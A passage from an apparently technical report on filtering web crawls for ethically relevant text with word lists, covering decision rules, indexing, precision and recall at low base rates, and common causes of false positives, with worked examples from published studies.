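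Nguyen and colleagues found that in their 6,800 Reddit posts, the correlation between a post's length and its number of matches was 0.59 for the first Moral Foundations Dictionary, 0.72 for MFD 2.0 and 0.98 for the eMFD. Counting eMFD matches is therefore almost the same as counting words. The many everyday words in the eMFD help explain this. The strong correlations disappeared when the researchers divided the number of matches by the length of the post.

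Requiring at least two matches instead of one increases the bias towards long texts. Under the same assumptions, the chance of two or more matches is about 1.7 per cent at 100 words and 59 per cent at 1,000. The long text is then about 34 times as likely as the short one to pass, up from about five times. A higher minimum removes pages that match by accident, but it also removes a much larger share of short moral passages than of long irrelevant ones.

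### Choosing a decision rule

Dividing the number of matches by the length of the text gives a rate, such as matches per 1,000 words, but a single match can give a very short text a high rate. The cybersecurity researchers reported that the prompts their filter selected from OpenOrca, a large public collection of prompts, had 1.4 matches on average and a keyword density of 0.8 per cent. Those selected from another collection, Alpaca, had slightly fewer matches, 1.2, but a density of 14.4 per cent, presumably because the prompts are much shorter. A curator who uses a rate may therefore also want a minimum length or a minimum number of matches.

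Another option is to require words from at least two themes close together. The table compares four rules on five invented pages, using the 25-word list. In these examples, the extractor has already removed menus and footers, and the program looks up lemmas.

| Page | Words | Matches | Any match | At least 3 matches | At least 10 per 1,000 words | Two themes within 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
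| The letter about the care home | 37 | 2 | selected | left out | selected | selected |
| "It isn't fair to dock her pay for a day she spent in hospital." | 14 | 1 | selected | left out | selected | left out |
| An essay on lying to dying patients | 1,500 | 24, many close together | selected | selected | selected | selected |
| The programme of a county fair | 400 | 10, all "fair" | selected | selected | selected | left out |
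| An online shop's terms and conditions | 3,000 | 6, far apart | selected | selected | left out | left out |

The first three pages are ethically relevant and the last two are not. Requiring at least three matches does worst, because it keeps both irrelevant pages and loses both short complaints. Requiring two themes works well on the letter, where "deceived" and "deserves" are four words apart, but it loses the sentence about docked pay. Many ordinary complaints involve only one theme, so this rule suits a curator who has plenty of text and can accept losing some of it.

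The county fair programme passes the minimum because the software counts "fair" ten times. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025), which searches crawled text for documents in particular languages, offers a choice between counting every occurrence and counting each distinct word once. If each distinct word counts once, the programme has one match and fails the minimum. The essay would still pass if it used at least three different words from the list.

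KréyoLID also uses a second list, of words that suggest a document is unwanted. The program keeps a document only if it scores high enough on the first list and its score on the second is not above a set tolerance. For ethics, a curator might put "showground" and "livestock" on the second list to exclude pages about county fairs, but this could also remove an essay on whether it is wrong to keep livestock.

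Weighted sums let some words count for more than others. A curator could give "unjust" three points and "equal" one, and select passages with at least four points. Published weights may have been designed for a different calculation. The standard eMFD score is the average weight of the matching words. If "suffer" is the only listed word in a text, the care score is 0.32 whether the text has 20 words or 2,000. This score helps a researcher see which foundation the matching words suggest, but it is a poor measure of how much of the text concerns ethics. For the first MFD and MFD 2.0, Nguyen and colleagues divided by the total number of words in the text instead.

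Even with a good rule, someone has to choose the threshold. In one post, a 140-word account of a sister's drug addiction, MFD 2.0 matched a single authority word, "refuses", in a clause about her turning down help. One match in 140 words is about 7 per 1,000, so the post would be labeled as being about authority at a threshold of 5 but not at 10. The post does contain a moral question, whether the writer may give up on the sister, but "refuses" has little to do with it.

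Curators can set the threshold by checking it against labelled examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, required its blocklist for text about AI to catch all 230 labelled documents while removing less than 10 per cent of the training data. Curators can also rank passages by score and take them from the top until they have enough. Ranking fixes the size of the selection in advance, but the last passages taken may be poor if the crawl contains less good material than expected.

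### Scanning the crawl or building an index

A program can apply all these rules by reading the crawl from beginning to end, but if the curator then adds "betray" to the list, the program has to read everything again. An inverted index avoids this. Like the index of a book, it records which documents contain each word and where. Building one takes time and disk space, but afterwards the program can look up "betray" without reading the documents that lack it.

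Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built such an index with the search software Elasticsearch. They indexed about 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus taken from Common Crawl. A Swiss language-model project had already filtered this text. The 634 gigabytes of German took nearly 8 hours to index. The French part was smaller but took about 15 hours, which the researchers attribute to dividing the index into too few pieces. In a separate test, 363 gigabytes of text from FineWeb produced an index of about 604 gigabytes.

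The researchers then searched for offensive words from a published dictionary, 53 of them in German. An exact-word search of the German index took 0.18 seconds on average, so searching for 25 words would take less than five seconds. Searches that allow for spelling mistakes were slower, averaging 3.5 seconds in German and 2.1 in French, although the abstract gives a time of under two seconds for all searches. These searches are also unsuitable for short ethical words, because "harm" is one letter away from "farm" and "fair" is one letter away from "hair".

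These times cover only finding the best matches and showing short extracts. A curator who wants every matching document still has to retrieve them all, and for a word as common as "fair" that could mean reading much of the corpus. The hit counts may also be too low, because Elasticsearch normally stops counting at 10,000 hits. The average counts for the three large indexes are all below that number, as they would be if some searches had reached the limit.

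Some normalisation happens when the index is built, and the curator can't undo it later without keeping a second copy of the text. The main version of the text in this index omits very common words, and Elasticsearch's standard English list of such words includes "not", so a search of that version for the phrase "not fair" would return every document with "fair". It also reduces words to stems by English rules, which turn "rights" into "right", so a search for "rights" would also return many driving directions. The same rules are applied to German and French text, which they don't suit. Altemir Marinas and colleagues also indexed an exact version without these changes, which lets a curator search for "rights" alone.

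For a fixed list and a single selection, scanning is simpler and, as Yelp's search for phone numbers showed, fast enough. An index is more useful while the curator is still writing the list, because the curator can see within seconds what a new entry would bring in. *KréyoLID* suggests a compromise that takes fewer resources: saving each document's vocabulary, or list of distinct words, and searching that instead. This is enough for an any-match rule, but the vocabulary does not record where the words occur, so a curator who wants two themes within 50 words of each other would still need the full text.

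## Measuring precision and recall on a crawl

Once curators have a word list and a decision rule, they can measure precision and recall by reading some of the selected passages and some of the rest. The figures are easy to misread because a word list's precision depends heavily on how much of the crawl is relevant.

### A million passages

In an invented example, a crawl contains 1,000,000 passages, of which 50,000 (5 per cent) are ethically relevant. A word list selects 60 per cent of the relevant passages, which is its recall. It also selects 10 per cent of the irrelevant passages, which is its false positive rate.

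The list finds 30,000 relevant passages. It also selects 10 per cent of the 950,000 irrelevant ones, which is 95,000 passages. Precision is therefore 30,000 out of 125,000, or 24 per cent. The table shows the results of applying the same list, with the same recall and false positive rate, to a million passages with a different base rate.

| Base rate | Correct selections | False positives | Precision |
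|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120,000 | 80,000 | 60% |
| 5% | 30,000 | 95,000 | 24% |
| 1% | 6,000 | 99,000 | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 600 | 99,900 | 0.6% |

At a base rate of 1 per cent, someone would have to read about 17 selected passages to find one that the curator wanted.

Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give the general formula. If x is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

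precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

The ratio r/f measures how much the list raises the odds that a passage is relevant. In the example it is 60/10, or 6, so the odds rise from 1:19 in the crawl to 6:19 in the selection. To reach 50 per cent precision without losing any recall, the curator would have to reduce the false positive rate from 10 per cent to about 3.2 per cent, or to about 0.6 per cent if the base rate were 1 per cent.

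The formula also explains why a test on a balanced set of examples overstates precision on a crawl. If half the test passages were relevant, the same list would have a precision of 86 per cent. A curator who tested it on 100 essays about ethics and 100 recipes might therefore expect much higher precision than the 24 per cent it achieves on the crawl.

Caswell and colleagues ran into this problem when they collected text in hundreds of less common languages with a program that identifies the language of a sentence. They illustrate it with a hypothetical program that finds 99 per cent of the text in some language and wrongly accepts only 0.01 per cent of everything else. If 10,000 of 100 billion web pages are in that language, the program finds 9,900 of them and wrongly accepts about 10 million others, so less than 0.1 per cent of the pages it collects are in the right language.

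Their results on a real crawl were also poor. They ran a program for 224 languages, which had a median F-score of 96.8 out of 100 on test sentences, on about 100 billion documents. For a selection of languages, people who spoke the language or a closely related one judged between 100 and 1,000 random sentences from the results. Median precision across these languages was 5.5 per cent.

Rarity only partly explained the program's low precision. The program also had a higher false positive rate on the web than in tests, which used clean sentences. Half of the text it labelled as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, consisted of English sentences that used the word "essay" at least three times, because "essay" contains letter sequences that are common in Oromo. An ethics list could also produce more false positives than expected if a curator tests it on newspaper articles and then runs it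 on online shops.

Filtering these collections with word lists raised median precision to 52.5 per cent. The filter kept only sentences in which at least 20 per cent of the words were in a dictionary of the language. Precision rose from 5 to 78 per cent for Oromo but stayed at 2 per cent for Swiss German. The filter kept nearly all the genuine text in the clean test sets (a median of 98.5 per cent), but nobody measured how much genuine text it removed from the crawl itself.

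### How common is moral talk?

A curator needs a rough idea of the base rate before trusting any estimate of precision. The best-measured figures come from conversation and social media. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) used recordings from 542 people in the United States whose phones ran an app that recorded a few moments of sound at intervals. At least three trained research assistants read each of the 50,961 transcribed snippets, and they found moral content in 4.7 per cent. In a separate study of 111,886 Facebook posts, a computer analysis found it in 2.2 per cent.

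People expect moral talk to be far more common than these measurements show. Atari and colleagues asked 581 other people how much of their daily conversation touched on morality, and the average estimate was 21.5 per cent. A curator who assumed this rate would expect the list in the worked example to have a precision of about 62 per cent. Its precision would be 23 per cent at the rate measured in conversation and 12 per cent at the Facebook rate.

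These rates depend on a broad definition. The research assistants looked for the five moral foundations and for general words of approval and disapproval. For example, they counted someone saying "I love you" as care, and someone finding a thing disgusting to look at as degradation. Neither is a judgement about right and wrong, so the rates would probably have been lower under a narrower definition. The people recorded came from earlier studies of meditation, breast cancer, marital separation and old age, so they weren't a random sample of Americans.

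The rate for a single theme is even lower. According to PsyPost's *Everyday talk contains less moral content than assumed, study finds*, fairness and cheating made up 47.5 per cent of the moral content on Facebook, and care and harm 31.4 per cent. Each theme therefore accounts for about 1 per cent of all posts or less. For a curator who wants only passages on fairness, the table's 1 per cent row may be the most realistic.

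Ethically relevant text could be more or less common on web pages than in conversation, because a crawl contains opinion columns and advice forums but also timetables and product descriptions. A page of 1,000 words also has more chances to include a moral judgement than a few seconds of speech. For the same reason, the base rate for pages will be higher than for passages from the same crawl. Curators can measure their own base rate by labelling a random sample of pages or passages, whichever they plan to select.

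### Estimating recall from the unselected passages

Estimating precision takes fairly little work because the selected passages are all in one place. In the worked example, a curator might read a random sample of 400 of the 125,000 selected passages and find 96 relevant ones. This gives an estimate of 24 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 20 to 28 per cent.

Recall also depends on the relevant passages that the list missed, and these are scattered among the 875,000 that it didn't select. There are 20,000 of them, about one in 44, but the curator doesn't know that. Suppose the curator reads 500 unselected passages at random and finds 11 relevant ones, or 2.2 per cent. Scaled up to the whole pool, this makes 19,250 misses, so the estimate of recall is

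30,000 / (30,000 + 19,250) = 61 per cent

This is very close to the truth, but 11 is a small number, and another sample of 500 passages could easily have contained 7 or 17. The 95 per cent interval (calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small proportions) runs from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent of the pool, or from about 10,800 to 34,100 misses. Recall could therefore be from about 47 to 74 per cent. Even this range assumes that the curator knows the exact number of correct selections, but that number is also an estimate.

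Reading ten times as many passages would narrow the range to between 56 and 65 per cent, if the share stayed at 2.2 per cent. With a base rate of 1 per cent, a sample of 500 would contain only about two missed passages, and the range would run from 32 to 86 per cent, which is too wide to be of much use.

Labelling errors also matter more in the larger pool. If labellers recognise every relevant passage but also accept 1 per cent of the irrelevant ones, the estimates will wrongly include about 8,550 misses in the unselected pool and only 950 successes in the selected one. Recall would then appear to be 52 per cent instead of 60, however many passages they read.

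A curator can improve the estimate by sampling the more promising passages more heavily. For example, suppose 75,000 of the unselected passages contain a word such as "betray" or "owe" that isn't on the list, and that they include 12,000 of the 20,000 misses. If the curator read 100 of those 75,000 passages and 400 of the other 800,000, then weighted each result by the size of its group, the margin of error on the number of misses would fall from about 11,500 to about 9,500. The gain is modest because most of the uncertainty comes from the 800,000, where relevant passages are rare.

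If the curator ignored those 800,000, the count would include only 12,000 misses and recall would appear to be 71 per cent. Sampling only the promising passages gives an upper limit on recall, but does not show how far below that limit it is.

### The lawyers who expected 75 per cent

Information-retrieval researchers faced this problem long before anyone filtered a web crawl. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) describes the classic case, a test of full-text search on documents for a large corporate lawsuit. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. The search software, IBM's STAIRS, could look for words in combination or close together.

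Two defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches and sent the lawyers the documents they found. The lawyers rated each document and could ask for further searches as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75 per cent of the relevant documents, the level the lawyers considered essential for the defence.

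Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. They sampled parts of the collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. A random sample of the unretrieved documents would have had to be very large, because relevant documents made up less than 2 per cent of the collection for most requests. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that the documents came from outside the search results.

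For the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, precision averaged 79 per cent and recall averaged 20 per cent. Recall ranged from 2.8 to 78.7 per cent, so at most one or two searches could have reached the lawyers' target. These recall figures are upper limits because the samples came only from the promising parts of the collection.

The lawyers had no direct way to notice the low recall, because they saw only the documents that the searches returned, and about four out of five of these were relevant. Blair and Maron tested whether the lawyers were mistaking high precision for high recall. Precision was somewhat higher, at 85.4 per cent, for the requests where the lawyer accepted the first set of results, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also asked the lawyers to repeat five searches at the terminal themselves. The lawyers' average recall was 15.2 per cent, compared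 with 10.7 per cent for the paralegals, but this difference was not significant either.

Blair and Maron attribute the low recall to searchers' difficulty in predicting which words the writers of useful documents will use. The same difficulty applies to ethics, but the 20 per cent figure doesn't, because the paralegals were answering specific requests and could require several words together, which tends to raise precision and lower recall. A broad ethics list that selects any page with one match would probably have much higher recall and lower precision. A curator could still easily repeat the lawyers' mistake by checking only a few hundred selected pages, because even if most of them are excellent, they provide no information about recall.

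### German passages and the people who labelled them

No published study appears to have measured the precision and recall of a word list covering fairness, harm, autonomy, deception and justice on a whole web crawl. The closest evidence comes from tests of moral dictionaries on smaller collections, and each test had a slightly different target.

The test by Becker and colleagues is the closest to what a curator does, because people read the passages that a dictionary retrieved. Their Moralization Corpus has 11,503 German passages of about five sentences, each with at least one word from DIMI. Two annotators with a background in linguistics independently decided whether each passage was a moralization, and an expert settled disagreements.

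The resulting shares (18 per cent in the training and development data, 45 per cent in the test data that experts reviewed again) measure DIMI's precision for moral arguments that support a demand, not for ethically relevant text in general. A sentence such as "He was ashamed of having lied to his brother" expresses a moral judgement but demands nothing. It could therefore count as neutral in this corpus even though a curator would want it. DIMI's precision is probably higher for ethically relevant text than for moralizing, but nobody has counted how many neutral passages are ethically relevant.

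The choice of texts has the opposite effect, because a crawl contains a lot of text that is less contentious than the newspapers and debates that Becker and colleagues searched. Even among their sources, precision varied more than sixfold. Moralizations made up 36.1 per cent of the passages from parliamentary debates and 33.6 per cent of those from opinion columns, but only 7.3 per cent of those from Wikipedia discussions and 5.5 per cent of those from non-fiction books. A curator who tested DIMI on political speeches would greatly overestimate its precision on history books.

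The annotators' agreement looks reassuring. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.71. Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each annotator had called 20 per cent of the passages moralizations, chance agreement would be 68 per cent, and a kappa of 0.71 would mean that they actually agreed on about 91 per cent. Most of that agreement would be on passages that both rejected. The dictionary's precision would be about 15 per cent if a passage counted as a moralization only when both annotators accepted it, and about 25 per cent if one annotator were enough.

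The extra review shows a limit of kappa, since two people can agree and both overlook the same thing. It added 278 moralizations to the test data. Without them, moralizations would have made up roughly 27 per cent of the test data instead of 45, so the review accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the test data and the rest of the data. The remainder may come from later checks, in which the team removed unusable passages, or from differences between the passages themselves.

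The experts relabelled about a quarter of the neutral test passages as moralizations. Relabelling the training data at the same rate would have raised its share of moralizations from 18 to about 38 per cent, with the same dictionary and texts. So 18 per cent is probably too low even as a measure of moralizing.

In another experiment, five members of the team relabelled the same 150 test passages. Two student assistants, who had worked on the project for a few months, labelled 23 to 24 per cent as moralizations. The three experts averaged 38 per cent, although the corpus labels 73 of the 150 (49 per cent) as moralizations. Five language models, given the same detailed instructions, labelled 59 per cent as moralizations. Becker and colleagues suggest that people recognised more moralizations as they became familiar with the project, because its definition is broader than the everyday idea of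 moralizing. A curator who hires new annotators or uses a language model could get a very different precision for the same list.

DIMI's recall can't be estimated from the corpus, because every passage in it contains a DIMI word. To estimate recall, someone would have to read passages that contain no DIMI words.

### Fifty tweets and four lexicons

*From Stance to Concern* does measure recall, since its annotators read the tweets whether or not a word matched. The test used 50 English tweets about the 2017 French election. For each tweet, the program decided whether each of ten categories applied, a virtue and a vice for each of the five moral foundations. An expert in moral psychology had answered yes to 66 of these 500 decisions. The table shows the results for the original lexicon of about 2,800 terms and for three expanded versions.

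| Lexicon | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 | 28 | 53 | 32% | 20% |
| 214 terms added | 17 | 58 | 49 | 23% | 26% |
| 995 terms added | 24 | 122 | 42 | 16% | 36% |
| 5,623 terms added | 43 | 181 | 23 | 19% | 65% |

The precision in the table comes directly from the counts. The published summary looks much better, with precision falling only from 33 to 30 per cent between the original lexicon and the largest one, while recall rises from 20 to 65 per cent. Those precision figures are averages across categories, weighted towards the categories that the expert had used most. Even a large number of wrong selections in a rarely used category therefore has little effect on the average.

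The counts are more useful to a curator, who has to store or read every selected passage. The largest lexicon selected 30 more passages correctly than the original and 153 more incorrectly. Its ratio of recall to false positive rate was about 1.6, compared with about 3 for the original and 6 for the list in the worked example. At a ratio of 1.6, the proportion of relevant passages is only slightly higher in the selection than in the full collection. The selection may still be worthwhile if a second filter follows.

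The sample is also very small. With only 66 positive labels, the recall of 65 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of about 53 to 76 per cent, and the true uncertainty is larger because labels for the same tweet are not fully independent. The labels are doubtful too, since the two annotators' agreement on the moral categories had a kappa of only 0.16. The researchers therefore used the labels of the annotator with expertise in moral psychology, but another expert's labels could have given different results.

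A second set of tweets, about Hurricane Sandy, suggests that the favourable trade-off between precision and recall was partly luck. In both collections, the researchers also matched words in the whole tweet instead of only in selected parts of its sentences, which is closer to what a curator would do. On the election tweets, the largest lexicon raised recall from 21 to 62 per cent, while weighted precision fell only from 34 to 32 per cent. On the hurricane tweets, the same added words raised recall from 23 to 49 per cent, but precision fell from 67 to 37 per cent.

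### Word lists against trained models

Nguyen and colleagues made a far larger comparison. They combined 87,135 labelled tweets, Reddit comments and sentences from news articles, and kept a tenth for testing. They compared three moral dictionaries with several other methods, including Mformer, a set of five classifiers they had trained on the rest of the data. Each method scored every text for each moral foundation.

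The measure was AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random text that expresses the foundation than to a random text that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Foundation | MFD | MFD 2.0 | eMFD | Embedding similarity | Best logistic regression | Mformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Care | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
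| Fairness | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Loyalty | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Sanctity | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The dictionaries did only a little better than guessing. Even the best dictionary result, 0.69 for care, means the wrong text would rank higher in about three of every ten pairs. The eMFD had an advantage because it was built from the same collection of news articles that supplied part of the test.

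Embedding similarity represents a foundation by the average vector of a few seed words and a text by the average vector of all its words. It did worse than the dictionaries on most foundations, probably because the many ordinary words in a text outweigh a moral word in the average.

Logistic regression is a simple statistical model that learns how much weight to give each feature of a text. The best version in the table used numerical summaries from a language model, but a version that used only word frequencies still scored 0.78 for care and 0.71 for sanctity. This second version ignored word order, as dictionaries do, so much of the dictionaries' disadvantage seems to come from which words they contain and how they weight them, not only from ignoring context. The regression was trained on texts like those in the test, so its advantage might shrink on a crawl.

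The test labels are lenient, because Nguyen and colleagues counted a text as positive for a foundation if even one annotator had marked it, although most texts in the Twitter collection had at least three annotations. The topics were also full of moral argument, including hate speech, elections and the #MeToo movement. Depending on the foundation, between 19 and 32 per cent of the texts were positive, far above the rates that Atari and colleagues found for moral content of any kind.

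AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a curator can't predict precision from it alone, but it helps in judging whether the worked example was realistic. For a list that only classifies each text as a match or not, AUC is (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2, counting ties as half a success. The example's invented list, with 60 per cent recall and a 10 per cent false positive rate, has an AUC of 0.75, higher than any of the three dictionaries reached on any foundation. Finding a single foundation may be harder than finding ethical text in general, but the invented list looks optimistic if anything, and it still produced three false positives for every correct selection.

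A low base rate would also lower Mformer's precision. When Nguyen and colleagues accepted the 20 per cent of test texts that scored highest for care, precision was 84 per cent and recall was 48 per cent. If Mformer made errors at the same rates on a collection where only 1 per cent of the texts were about care, its precision would be roughly 10 per cent.

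## Passages that match but are not about ethics

In the million-passage example, the word list selected about three irrelevant passages for every relevant one. These false positives have different causes, and a fix that removes one kind may not affect another, so it helps to know which causes are common.

Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Right Words*, tested LIWC, a program that social scientists use to count words in psychological categories. They took 1,000 Facebook posts that each contained a LIWC word for positive or negative emotion, and asked three judges whether the word helped to express that emotion. A majority of the judges said it did in 70.4 per cent of the posts. One annotator then sorted 100 of the errors by cause.

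| Cause | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sense | "play" a video on a games console | 38 |
| Negation | "don't be afraid to fail" | 16 |
| Wrong part of speech | a "play" at the theatre | 15 |
| A wish | wanting more time to "play" | 6 |
| Stem matches an unrelated word | "numb*" matches "number" | 5 |
| Other | sarcasm, memes, other languages | 24 |

The published counts add up to 104, so they are approximate. Negation and wishes would rarely cause errors in a search for ethics, because someone who writes "that isn't fair" or "I wish they'd been honest" is still making a moral judgement. Without those two rows, wrong senses and wrong parts of speech make up 53 of the remaining 82 errors. The proportions would also differ on a web crawl, where copyright notices are more common than in Facebook posts.

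The judges were lenient and accepted "Happy New Year" as an expression of positive emotion. Schwartz and colleagues also cite an earlier test of LIWC on posts to an online breast cancer support group, in which precision was 31 per cent.

### Other senses, names and set phrases

The table gives invented false positives for the five themes. Some depend on words such as "fairness", "deception" and "just", which are not in the 25-word example list but which a curator might well add.

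| Theme | Ordinary sentence | Name or title | Set phrase or technical term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Expect fair skies until Friday. | She knitted a Fair Isle jumper. | The board obtained a fairness opinion before the merger. |
| Harm | My knees hurt after the long run. | *The Hurt Locker* is on at nine. | Harmful if swallowed. |
| Autonomy | The scooter's battery has an autonomy of 40 kilometres. | We drove to Liberty, Missouri. | By using this site you consent to cookies. |
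| Deception | Two villages lie north of the lake. | The ship reached Deception Island at dawn. | Our deception software sets up decoy servers. |
| Justice | The bus had just left. | Justice Roberts joined the court in 2005. | The company announced a rights issue at 40p a share. |

Many of these passages use a listed word in another sense. "Autonomy" often means battery life or driving range in product descriptions translated from French or Italian, where the word for autonomy also has those meanings. "Just" is usually an adverb, so listing it would select a very large number of irrelevant pages. If the program reduces "rights" to "right", it also matches phrases such as "right turn".

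Some sentences use a listed word in its normal meaning and are irrelevant only because nobody has done anything wrong. Examples are a sentence about knees that hurt and one about a frost that harms tomato plants. A program that identifies word senses perfectly would still accept both.

Capital letters help to identify names, but writers also capitalise headlines and the first words of sentences. Some names are safer to exclude than others. A page about Deception Island, off the coast of Antarctica, is unlikely to be about lying, but a page that mentions Justice Roberts could easily be about justice.

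Legal and commercial phrases can use a word in nearly its ethical sense. A fairness opinion is a letter in which a financial adviser says whether the price in a merger is fair to shareholders. "Fair" here means roughly what it means in a moral argument, but the letter is a routine part of the deal. Terms of service also mention consent, liability and abuse as a matter of routine. Text extractors remove many notices at the bottom of pages, but they often keep terms of service because these are the main text of their own page.

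Technical terms are easier to recognise if the curator knows the field. In electronics, "bias" is a steady voltage or current that engineers apply to a component so that it works in the right range. In statistics, it is a systematic error in an estimate. An article about statistical bias may also discuss whether the error is unfair to someone, so excluding all statistics articles would lose some relevant text.

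Keyword stuffing, where site owners repeat words to attract search engines, is harder to filter out with counting rules. Here is an invented example from a lender's website:

> Fair loans, fair rates, honest fair lender, your rights, no unfair fees, fair credit for all.

The 25-word list has six matches in these 16 words, covering three different words and two themes, fairness and justice. The text therefore passes all four decision rules compared earlier, including the one that requires two themes within 50 words. It would still pass a rule that requires three matches if each distinct word were counted only once.

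### Relevant pages in the wrong category

Some false positives matter only if the curator sorts passages by theme. Nguyen and colleagues found two such cases in Reddit posts. The posts come from a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, so nearly all of them are ethically relevant.

MFD 2.0 assigned the 140-word post about a sister's addiction to the authority category because it contains the word "refuses". The post is about what the writer owes the sister, so care or loyalty would have been a better category.

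The other is that the same list counts "father" as an authority word and "mother" as a care word. This affected many of the family posts, since 1,472 contained "father" and 2,180 contained "mother". For example, a post about a father who stayed up all night with a sick child would get a point for authority.

Neither case shows the list selecting a page unrelated to ethics. But on a crawl, the same entries would also match family trees and complaints that a printer refuses to print. They would also skew any attempt to balance the themes. For example, a curator who wanted equal amounts of text about care and authority could fill part of the authority portion with pages that merely mention fathers.

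### Neutral reports

People can reasonably disagree about whether a neutral report on a moral subject is a false positive. The two passages on child poverty from Becker and colleagues show why. One complains about a mayor's silence, and the other notes that researchers are collecting data.

Both passages mention child poverty and politicians and use the words in the same sense, but only the complaint uses them to support a demand. Becker and colleagues call the research note a "neutral value-referring instance".

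The broadest of the four meanings of "ethically relevant" covers text that names ethical topics, so a curator using it would keep both passages. Under this report's definition, the research note is a false positive because nobody in it judges anything to be right or wrong. Omitting the note would be an error if the curator were measuring how much attention a corpus gives to child poverty.

Reports of other people's judgements are harder to classify. In the invented sentence "The bishop called the benefit cut unjust", the reporter takes no position, but the sentence depicts a moral judgement, so it fits this report's definition. It would probably count as neutral in the Moralization Corpus unless the passage used the bishop's view to support a demand. Court reports and history books contain many such sentences, so whether they are counted as ethically relevant could change a list's measured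 precision considerably.

Language models can also mislabel neutral reports. Becker and colleagues examined passages that models had wrongly labelled as moralizations and found that, in many models, words such as "duty", "responsibility" and "wrong" triggered the label even in descriptions and quotations.

A curator can give neutral reports on moral subjects their own label, so that a single precision figure doesn't hide the disagreement over whether they are errors. Suppose that 100 selected passages include 24 that make moral judgements, 30 neutral reports and 46 that are about something else. Precision is 24 per cent if the neutral reports count as errors and 54 per cent if they don't. If the curator publishes all three counts, other people can calculate the figure that suits their purpose.

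### Dropping ambiguous words

The simplest repair is to delete words that have several common meanings. Schwartz and colleagues automated this by giving each word a score:

score = (share of uses with the most common part of speech × share of those with the most common sense)²

Suppose, with invented figures, that "fair" is an adjective in 80 per cent of its uses, and that 60 per cent of those mean "just". The score is (0.8 × 0.6)², or about 0.23. The researchers squared the product because the use that the list's makers had in mind and the use in the post have to match.

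They then removed words that scored below a minimum and recalculated precision on the same 1,000 posts. The last column follows from their figures.

| Minimum score | Matches kept | Precision | Share of correct matches kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 70.4% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 815 | 71.3% | 83% |
| 0.50 | 471 | 77.3% | 52% |
| 0.90 | 237 | 75.5% | 25% |

A minimum of 0.50 raised precision by about seven points but removed nearly half of the list's correct matches. About 340 of the 529 lost matches had been correct, so the deleted words had a precision of about 64 per cent, only moderately lower than that of the words that stayed.

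If the same happened with an ethics list, precision in the million-passage example would rise from 24 to about 31 per cent, while recall would fall from 60 to 31 per cent. Schwartz and colleagues consider such a trade reasonable for social media, where researchers have millions of posts and can skip some. A curator with two billion pages might agree, as long as the lost passages resemble the ones that remain. They may not, because deleting an everyday word like "fair" and keeping a formal one like "impartial" would remove many ordinary people's complaints and leave a larger share of official prose.

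The score also measures only how consistently people use a word, so a word that nearly always has an irrelevant meaning would score well. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the most common sense may not be the intended one.

### Checking the part of speech

A curator can keep "fair" in the word list and run a part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Counting "fair" and "just" only when they are adjectives excludes "county fair" and "the bus had just left". The tagger doesn't help with "fair skies", where "fair" is an adjective, or with villages that "lie" north of a lake, where "lie" is a verb, as it is when it means "say something untrue".

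In the Facebook posts, wrong parts of speech caused 15 of the errors and wrong senses caused 38, so even a perfect part-of-speech tagger would have fixed only a minority. Strict filtering by part of speech also loses relevant text. A curator who accepts "fair" only as an adjective would miss "They never played fair", and one who accepts "harm" only as a verb would miss "he did her great harm". Tagging mistakes would remove more relevant text.

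### Checking the sense of each match

In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for mentions of demographic groups in Common Crawl to study how web text describes people of different religions, nationalities and so on. They combined a list of 97 keywords in ten classes with word-sense disambiguation, which means deciding which meaning a word has in a particular sentence.

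The keywords alone produced many false positives. "Vegan" matched a nail colour, "blind" matched people who are blind to their own mistakes, "poor" matched poor reviews and "Christian" matched a photographer's first name. WordNet's senses do not distinguish Asian visitors from Asian cuisine, so the researchers wrote their own short definition for each keyword, such as "a person who is a vegan".

For training data, the researchers took 1,000 random Common Crawl sentences for each keyword. A large language model, Mixtral-8x22B, explained how each sentence used the keyword and then answered yes, no or unsure to whether it referred to such a person. They used these answers to train a much smaller model, which receives a sentence, a keyword and its definition and accepts or rejects the match. They ran keyword matching and the smaller model on sentences from more than three million English documents.

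The two models' answers had an average kappa of about 0.59. The researchers also labelled sentences by hand for a small set of keywords, and kappa was similar among people and between people and the models, at 0.56 to 0.70. They conclude that the models are nearly as good as people at this task. But they do not report precision with and without the second step, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The agreement between the two models is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the smaller one learned from the larger one's answers and could have learned its mistakes.

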